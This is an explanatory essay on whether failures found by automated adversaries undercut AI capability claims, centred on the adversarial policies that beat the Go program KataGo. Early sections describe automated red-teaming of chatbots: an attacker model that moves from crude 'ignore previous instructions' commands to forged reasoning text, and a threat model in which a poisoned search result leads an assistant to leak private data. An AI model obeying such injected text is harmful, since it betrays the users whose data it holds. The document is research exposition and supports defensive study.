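# Should failures found only by automated adversaries count against AI capability claims?

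## What automated adversaries do and what capability claims say

An automated adversary is a program that searches for inputs or strategies that make an AI system fail. The best-known case involves KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than the strongest human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Does this result count against the claim that KataGo is superhuman at Go?

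A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do, usually does, does better than people, or will not do. When a search turns up a case that seems to contradict such a claim, the same question arises for image classifiers, driving software and chatbots: whether the failure should count against the claim. Here, a found failure means one discovered through such a search and not through ordinary use or testing. Much of the disagreement is about competence, the underlying ability or knowledge, as distinct from performance on a given occasion.

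Researchers have studied such failures since at least 2004, when they found them in the simple classifiers used by spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025). The subject grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, got a leading image classifier to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" by making changes a person could hardly see. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded from such results that classifiers with excellent test scores were "not learning the true underlying concepts". The method reached chatbots when Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for another. By 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*,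 were able to compare 18 techniques on 33 models and defences. In 2026, AI agents began to run and redesign the searches. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote new search algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones, and Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, had an agent rewrite whole attack programs, where earlier methods had refined single prompts. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model with about as much computing power as the company uses for the later training stages of its commercial models. The model found more successful attacks than human testers had in the same scenarios, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that it would not.

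### How the searches work

Some searches follow gradients. A neural network turns an input into an output by a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone who holds its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. Szegedy and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that made the network assign *l* to the altered image *x* + *r*. In practice they minimised

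*c*·|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*),

where the loss is low when the network favours label *l* and the constant *c* sets the price of a visible change. Text is more awkward, since nobody can alter a word by one percent, but the same arithmetic can rank possible replacements for each word.

An attacker without the weights can still search for failures by querying the system repeatedly, keeping the changes to the input that seem to bring it closer to failing. This usually takes more attempts, and it depends on the responses giving some indication of how near the system is to a failure. An attacker can also develop an attack on a model they own and then try it on one they don't. Success on the second model is called transfer, and its rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that they fooled one network every time. When they showed the images to other networks,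 the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

When the system under test acts over many steps, as in a game, testers can search for failures by training an opponent against it. The opponent repeatedly plays a fixed copy of the system, and training reinforces whatever wins. Because the system does not learn from these games, the opponent can specialise in its weaknesses.

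The remaining approach uses a language model as the attacker. Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for a target chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive answers. They could then train the question-writing model on the questions that had drawn offensive answers. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker draft an attack, test it on the target and revise it based on the result. They trained the targets to resist at the same time, so the attacker had to keep finding new attacks. Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions, but later it forged text that the target treated as its own reasoning.

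### Access, threat models and attack success rates

The techniques an automated search can use depend on its access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights. Gray-box access excludes the weights but allows free queries of the model's internal outputs, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or moves. Black-box access provides only the final outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that following gradients requires white-box access, searches guided by output probabilities require gray-box access, and plain querying or transfer requires only black-box access. These labels are not always used consistently. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, but it often received the target's word probabilities too, which Casper and colleagues would class as gray-box.

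White-box attacks use a model's weights, which few outsiders ever have for a commercial model. NIST says these attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. It considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has.

Access is one part of a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. *GPT-Red* gives a fairly specific one. The attacker wants, for example, to make an AI assistant leak private data. It may alter one search result, or a few unprotected files, that the assistant will read while working. It can usually see the user's latest message, and it gets a limited number of trial runs. It may not change the user's instructions, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. These checks matter because an attacker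 that could rewrite anything would always succeed, and we would learn nothing about the assistant from its success.

Automated adversaries are one form of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave to learn its weaknesses. Human red teams came first and are still used, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that they cannot cover the range of situations a language model might encounter. This is the main argument for automating the work.

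Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals judged to have been met under a stated number of tries and a stated judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked). The definition includes both conditions because usage differs. Mazeika and colleagues count the percentage of individual test inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour, whereas Wallace and colleagues count the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. If each try works one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the first method gives 1% and the second, with a hundred tries per scenario, gives about 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail because they overlook such differences.

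### Two failure rates

The dispute over found failures turns on two quantities. Write *f*(*x*) for the chance that a system fails on input *x*, and let *D* be a distribution of inputs, for instance the questions that customers send in a typical month. The average failure rate is

*p*(*D*) = the expected value of *f*(*x*) when *x* comes from *D*.

Now suppose that an adversary picks the input, with a budget *B* of queries, computing time or money. Different searches will deliver different inputs, and the quantity of interest belongs to the best of them:

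*w*(*B*) = the highest expected value of *f*(*x*) that any permitted search costing at most *B* can achieve.

Average-case performance, measured by *p*(*D*), is how well a system does on inputs from a stated distribution. Worst-case performance, measured by *w*(*B*), is how well it does on the most damaging input an adversary can find within stated limits. A larger budget can raise *w* but never lower it. *w* also cannot fall below *p* if the adversary may use inputs from *D* and has enough budget to draw one at random.

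A red-teaming exercise runs only some of the possible searches, so a success gives a lower bound on *w*(*B*), but a lack of success doesn't give an upper bound. Game theorists have a related measure, exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed strategy, beyond the value of the game. Wang and colleagues note that a trained opponent also gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and that nobody can compute the exact figure for Go because the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions.

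The two rates can be far apart. In an invented example, a system takes seven-digit codes as input and fails on exactly one of the ten million possible codes, all equally common in use. Its average failure rate is 0.0000001. A tester who tries a thousand codes at random has about one chance in ten thousand of finding the bad one, and would need about 30 million random draws for a 95% chance.

But suppose the system's reported confidence drops slightly for each digit that matches the bad code. A search can then find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and reach the failure within 70 queries. The failure rate on that input is 1. This figure and the one from the random tests are both correct, and the system is the same in both. The search succeeds because the confidence score shows when a digit matches. Without that hint, a search with a thousand queries would do no better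 than the thousand random tests.

Szegedy and colleagues found that their digit classifiers were still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that a person could barely read the digits. Changes less than a tenth as large, chosen by a search, reduced the accuracy to zero. The researchers described the images altered by the search as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

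Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing needs at least 1/ε trials to show with confidence that a failure rate is below ε. A car company that can tolerate one at-fault crash in 100 million miles must therefore drive at least 100 million miles to check. Because rare failures also provide little data to guide a search, they collected data from earlier, weaker versions of the same AI agent, which failed more often and in related ways, and used it to train a predictor of which starting conditions would cause failures. In the typical case, random testing of a simulated walking body took about 110,000 episodes to produce one fall, and the guided search took 33. For a simulated car, the figures were about 1,000 and 5. The guided search drew its candidates from the same distribution as the random tests, so the agent would eventually have met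 these failures anyway.

Sometimes the search changes the distribution of questions. Perez and colleagues first used a question-writing model without special training to produce half a million questions, and the target chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. After they trained the question-writer to provoke such replies, the same chatbot's rate passed 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in some version of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Both percentages are averages over different sets of questions, so describing the chatbot with either one requires stating which version of the question-writer was used.

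### Four kinds of capability claim

Capability claims differ in which of these quantities they concern, if either.

- It can do X: the system has the ability to do X under some stated conditions. Example: "This model can prove research-level theorems."
- It usually does X: the system succeeds at a high rate on a stated distribution of inputs. Example: "This classifier reads 98% of handwritten digits correctly."
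- It does X better than people: the system outperforms a stated group of people at the same task. Example: "KataGo plays Go better than the best professionals."
- It will not do Y: no input that the threat model allows leads the system to do Y. Example: "This assistant will not send your files to a stranger, whatever is on the web pages it reads."

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has separate terms for two of these. Reliability means consistently performing an intended function under the conditions the system was designed for, which is close to "usually does X". Robustness means behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system act harmfully, and the claim that a system "will not do Y" is a strong form of it. A low *p*(*D*) supports the claim of reliability. The claim that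 the assistant will never leak a file is true only if *w*(*B*) is zero at whatever budget the attacker has.

Comparisons with people are harder to classify, because speakers seldom say which rate they mean. "Superhuman at Go" could mean that the program wins more often against its usual opponents than any professional would. It could also mean that the program cannot lose to any opponent a professional would beat. There was little reason to distinguish the two meanings until the search that produced the odd opponent that beat KataGo.

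## How a superhuman Go program was beaten by a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, and dead if it cannot escape capture. The game ends when both players pass in turn, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

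KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches before it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human. In their main test, KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

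### Training an opponent for a single program

The adversary could query KataGo's network freely (gray-box access), but during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It began as a small network with random weights, so at first it could not play Go.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. A program that trains against itself can predict its opponent's reply by working out what it would play in the same position. This method would have mispredicted KataGo's replies, so whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network.

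An adversary that starts out playing at random loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against early, weak versions of KataGo, which its developers had kept, and moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won a set share of its games. Once the adversary could beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move.

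The whole run took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100, a graphics processor used for AI training. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate of that computing power, which reduces the share to about 10%.

With 600 visits per move, the finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%, but even at the low end the adversary would win most games against a program far stronger than the best professionals.

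### The passing attack

The first successful adversary had used a different method. It secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured the stray stones but passed instead. The adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead, because the usual rules for computer Go score the board as it stands and count an area with stones of both colours as nobody's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

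Two people finishing such a game would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and score it as a win for KataGo. Critics have therefore called the result a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that they had configured it to play by them and switched off the optional features that make it pass the way people do.

This answers the objection, but the passing attack also never beat KataGo at superhuman strength, which is a more serious limitation. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The adversary also lost all of 1,000 games once a hand-written rule kept KataGo from passing too early.

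### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues kept the hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. This adversary could not win by passing, and it found the cyclic attack, which produced the 97% and 72% figures.

The adversary first forms a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere while the ring's liberties run out, and the adversary captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

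In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

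KataGo loses the ring whichever rules the players use, and it had many chances to prevent the capture, so the scoring can't explain the defeat.

More search helps KataGo up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move, each showing its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But those games were against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, trained against deeper search, set traps that took longer to close. The researchers took five positions from games this version had won against KataGo at a million visits. Given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

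### Why it matters that amateurs beat the adversary

One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It ranked so low because it plays poor moves from the opening onwards and gives away most of the board. Against KataGo, one large capture makes up for these losses. But a person who sees that the ring is in danger can capture the small group inside it, which leaves the adversary hopelessly behind.

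This evidence has a gap because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, which was the wrong model for them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary's success carried over poorly even to some other versions of KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether they had found an exploit. Anyone with enough computing power might beat KataGo by training a better Go program, but that would show only that KataGo is imperfect, which was already known. An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than winning through general skill.

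Non-transitivity also limits how much a rating can predict. The Elo system gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference, which works only if players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that Go comes closer to meeting this condition as players get stronger. The adversary's wins over a top-rated program are an exception.

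### Other programs and a human player

To check whether KataGo simply had an unusual bug, Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without retraining, against two other Go programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies throughout these games, so its opponents' moves repeatedly differed from its predictions.

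These win rates are low compared with 97%, but a beginner could expect to win essentially no games against either program. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 online essay about the attack, one of the paper's authors points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 in the world. David Wu, who created KataGo, reports there that he entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three badly misjudged them. The weakness was therefore widespread, even though an adversary trained on KataGo could seldom steer the other programs into such positions.

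Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player, then studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack himself, without a computer's help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available at the time, a version of KataGo run by somebody outside the research team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He won again against KataGo and Leela Zero playing at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

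Pelrine's wins show that the cyclic attack is a general plan that a person can learn from examples and adapt to a new game. Some adversarial inputs are patterns too finely tuned for a person to reproduce, or sequences that work only if every step is exact, but this result can't be discounted on those grounds.

### Wu's explanation

Wu's account of the weakness, given in the same discussion, starts from how KataGo's network moves information around the board. The network is convolutional, so in each layer every point combines its own information with that of its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone therefore moves only one point per layer and has to pass through many layers.

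Wu suggests that such a network could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a total of three arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the total passed on to the west is four. Other totals travel in the opposite direction. If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, every total stops when it reaches an end of the group, with each liberty counted once.

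In a hypothetical ring of twelve stones, each stone is next to one liberty that no other stone touches. A total moving around the ring correctly reaches twelve after twelve layers. But because the ring has no end, the total keeps growing, and after another twelve layers it reaches 24. The group then appears to have twice as many liberties as it has, so the network rates it as safe when it is close to capture.

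A correct method would have to track which liberties it has already counted. That would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and training does little to favour it if the simple method almost never fails. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he writes, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings are common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape, so the network can learn those separately.

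Two kinds of evidence support Wu's explanation. When he edited problem positions so that the ring no longer closed, but kept the inner group surrounded and the tactics the same, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect by changing a single stone. They also compared the network's internal activity before and after such changes and found the clearest differences in a few channels of one layer. Both tests show that the closed ring triggers the error, but neither traces the liberty count itself, so the double counting remains a hypothesis. Wu is more than 70% confident that the main reason is a convolutional network and too few examples, even if his details are wrong.

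Later work has cast doubt on the convolutional half of that idea. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a transformer, which can relate each part of the board to every other part within a single layer, and trained the new program from scratch on its own games. They estimate that at 65,536 visits it plays slightly above the level of the best human in history. A version with slightly weaker settings won two of three games against professionals.

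The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning (further training that starts from an existing network), it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The fine-tuning alone took almost three-quarters as much computing power as training the transformer did, but the result shows that a program can have this weakness without using a convolutional network. Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

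Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would escape the problem. Their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where there is less distance to cover, which counts against that possibility. They suspect the training method instead, since a program that only plays against its equal may never encounter the positions that would expose a flaw. That fits the other half of Wu's explanation, the lack of examples. A transformer could also learn to count step by step, so double counting may survive in some form.

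### Attempts to repair KataGo

If the network's training included too few rings, adding more should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary had won none of 400 games against the updated network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

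Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of the same training would remove the weakness. They report that fine-tuning brought the original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo back up from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. Their introduction doesn't give the search level for this figure, which matters because search affects the win rate. Against KataGo's May 2024 network, for example, their best adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits of search and 56% at 65,536. It still captured rings, but they were larger and more oblong.

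They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which that network becomes superhuman. It worked much less well against deeper search. After Wu added examples of the attack to the training games, its win rate against the May 2024 network fell to zero at 512 visits.

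One could object that KataGo's developers added only a few adversarial games because they also wanted to preserve its normal play, so Tseng and colleagues ran a more intensive defence. For nine rounds, they trained a defender against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved defender, with 18% of the defender's games played against the adversary. With enough search, the ninth-round defender could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and it was still clearly superhuman in ordinary play. But a new adversary, fine-tuned against this defender without any further defender training, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

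Two more adversaries, which had no access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% and 91% of games against the ninth-round defender at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only about 5%, so the defence gave some protection against opponents without that access.

The main results, of which Wang and colleagues measured the first three and Tseng and colleagues the rest, are as follows.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
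|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
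| KataGo, May 2024 | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Ninth-round defender | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth-round defender | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries' win rates do not fall steadily as KataGo's defensive training continues. The May 2024 network had more of this training than the December 2023 network but lost more often. This may be due more to the adversaries than to KataGo, because training an adversary is unpredictable. The adversary that did best against the May 2024 network also beat the December 2023 network more often at 65,536 visits than the adversary trained specifically against that older network, despite having much less fine-tuning. A low win rate in the table can therefore mean either that the network defends well or that the adversary's training happened to go badly.

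Defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defenders did not generalize well to new versions of the attack, although the versions differ mainly in the size, shape and position of the inner group and the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The networks had seen many rings by then and had apparently learned only about those particular rings, which counts against the simplest reading of Wu's explanation, that a modest number of examples would fix the problem.

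Pelrine also tried the newer attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked only when KataGo did no real search, and it failed at 256 and 512 visits. One of the newer cyclic attacks took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The version with the larger ring was easier, and he won with it on his third try, at 4,096 visits. The transformer, at 65,536 visits, was the easiest to beat.

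The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues left them out because their attack software would have needed substantial changes to run them. The win rates in the table therefore do not apply to those networks or any later ones.

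## The view that every such failure counts

The plainest statement of this view is the title of the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Its author had wrongly assumed that any program able to beat KataGo must be a strong all-round player and that no person could repeat its wins.

The essay first appeared as *Go has been un-solved*. Commenters objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody had done for Go, and the author changed the title. A single game lost from a winning position would refute the claim that a program plays perfectly, but "superhuman" is a comparison with people, so a critic of that claim also needs evidence about how people play.

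Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on the attack, told the Financial Times that people had again been "far too hasty" in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence. Gary Marcus, a scientist and a sceptic about current AI, quotes the remark with approval in *David beats Go-liath*. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, really understood the game. He takes Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will generalise to new circumstances.

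Intelligence and understanding involve more than winning at Go. Russell also co-authored the paper by Wang and colleagues, which has "superhuman" in its title and uses the word for KataGo throughout. The two positions are compatible if a program can outplay every professional in normal games without understanding Go as well as people think it does. The essay's claim is only about playing strength, which makes it easier to test.

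### The argument against superhuman status

Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A system is superhuman at a task if it is better at the task than people are.
2. The task of playing Go includes answering any legal move an opponent chooses.
3. People can learn a method that consistently beats KataGo.
4. Therefore KataGo is not superhuman at Go.

It is hard to dispute that the task of playing Go includes handling every legal move. Opponents are supposed to look for weaknesses, whereas the maker of an image classifier might reasonably say that nobody was meant to feed it doctored photographs. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly for this reason. They add that a Go program faces no basic trade-off between playing well in normal games and playing well against an attacker.

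People could learn a winning method against KataGo in 2022 and against its December 2023 network, which Pelrine also beat by hand. This may not be true of the current program. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse in 2026, after the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, had won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Morse said that Shin had not used the cyclic attack and that it would no longer work, because the developers had trained KataGo on cyclic positions. He offered no test results, and Tseng and colleagues had found new versions of the attack that beat networks with this kind of training. But the newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether Morse is right about the 2026 program.

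The fact that people can beat KataGo also does not by itself show that they are better at Go. The essay's author thinks the match score settles the question, even if the winner prepared with a computer. Some commenters disputed this. If the winner of a match is always the better player, the ranking becomes circular, because the adversary beats KataGo, amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs. The argument works if "better than people" means that no person can consistently beat the program. On that reading, a single winning method that people can learn is enough to refute the claim, however many professionals the program beats.

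### Exploitability

Game theory offers some support for judging a player by its worst opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let *V* be the value of the game, which is the average result a player can guarantee by playing perfectly. Let *b*(*π*) be the best response to a strategy *π*, the reply that costs *π* the most. A player who uses *π* then risks losing

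*V* − *v*(*π*, *b*(*π*)),

where *v* is that player's average result. When the two seats differ, as in poker, exploitability is the average of this loss over both.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would earn the opponent 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chose each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of 0, and one who always chose rock would have the maximum of 1.

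Ordinary results can hide this bias. The rock-heavy player breaks even against opponents who choose evenly among the three options, no matter how many games they play. Timbers and colleagues saw something similar when they used a standard learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The agent lost an average of 0.72 chips per game to a well-trained opponent. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 chips per game, slightly more than a best response could win against a player who acts at random.

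Full-scale poker programs had the same weakness. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, reports a test of entrants to the Annual Computer Poker Competition using a fairly simple search for good replies. The search showed that they were four times as exploitable as a player who folds every hand. Timbers and colleagues note that the same search could exploit a surprising number of the competition's winners. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence of how a player would do against an opponent who has studied it.

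### The argument from security

People who design secure systems have their own reason to count such failures. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a defender can't tell how much an attacker has learned. On this principle, a weakness counts even if no one has used it.

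A failure exists before a search finds it. Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the KataGo research, told Marcus that the team first composed a board position by hand and saw KataGo misjudge it completely. After that, Gleave said, "finding an attack wasn't that hard". Anyone who looked could have found the blind spot, and KataGo's developers could not ensure that the first person to find it would publish it.

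One commenter on the essay accepted this reasoning and was pleased that researchers had found a flaw that developers could now remove. The essay's author was unsure whether KataGo had one or two bugs that extra training would fix or whether there would always be another exploit, which the author thought would be very worrying. Newly trained adversaries later beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, which looks more like the second possibility.

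The security principle applies less well to KataGo. It was made for systems that are supposed to withstand every attack, so one successful attack shows that they have failed. KataGo's developers were trying to build a strong player, and saying that a program plays better than people does not mean saying that it can withstand every attack.

### Contradictions in a chess engine's evaluations

When an adversary beats a game-playing program, the program must have made a mistake somewhere. Its evaluations of individual positions are harder to check, and if it plays better than any person, nobody can grade them.

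In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) get round this by searching for contradictions. If a forecasting program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. In general, the tester picks a relation *P* among inputs and a relation *Q* among answers, such that whenever the inputs satisfy *P*, the correct answers must satisfy *Q*. If the inputs satisfy *P* but the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can find such an error without knowing the correct answers, but cannot tell which answer is wrong.

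Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays above human level. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each check compares the ratings of positions that should be equally good.

| Check | What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
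| Board transformation | rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | playing the move the engine prefers | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | exchanging White's and Black's setups | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare. The highest rates also come from artificial positions, and each of these had several chances to fail because the researchers applied seven transformations and kept the biggest difference. But some of the errors are serious. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. It estimated Black's winning chances at 68% before the move and 0% after it.

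These results come from an engine that examined 400 positions per evaluation. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest contradictions and varies them. The algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling against an engine that examined 1,600 positions per evaluation.

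Fluri and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on such a model to make correct decisions, which they see as a major barrier to using current models for critical decisions. They still call Leela superhuman. A contradiction shows that the engine misjudged at least one of two positions, but a person might have rated both less accurately. The checks are therefore better evidence against trusting any one evaluation than against the claim that Leela plays better than people.

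### Can any player pass?

Every imperfect player loses to some strategy. Morse says this is true of people as well as programs. Anyone who hunts for Shin Jinseo's mistakes will find some, he says, and he calls doing the same to KataGo "kind of rude". If every such mistake counted against a player's standing, no player could be considered strong.

Exploitability makes the difficulty worse. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since each loses every game to its best response. Similarly, if a perfect Go player would beat KataGo, the best professional and a beginner every time, all three are equally exploitable. The measure then gives no reason to call KataGo superhuman or to rank any person above it.

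A player who can't be exploited also doesn't always win the most. Lantz observes that perfect poker wins less money than it could because it does not take full advantage of weak opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors example, choosing evenly against the rock-heavy player earns nothing on average, while always playing paper earns 0.1 per game, even though it would lose every game to an opponent who always played scissors. Which player is better depends on the opponents they are likely to meet.

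Researchers who compare programs across many games rarely have exploitability figures. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, note that KataGo's kind of search cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden information, and that methods that are designed to minimise it typically don't scale to complex games. They ranked their programs by tournament results, using rating methods that allow for rock-paper-scissors cycles.

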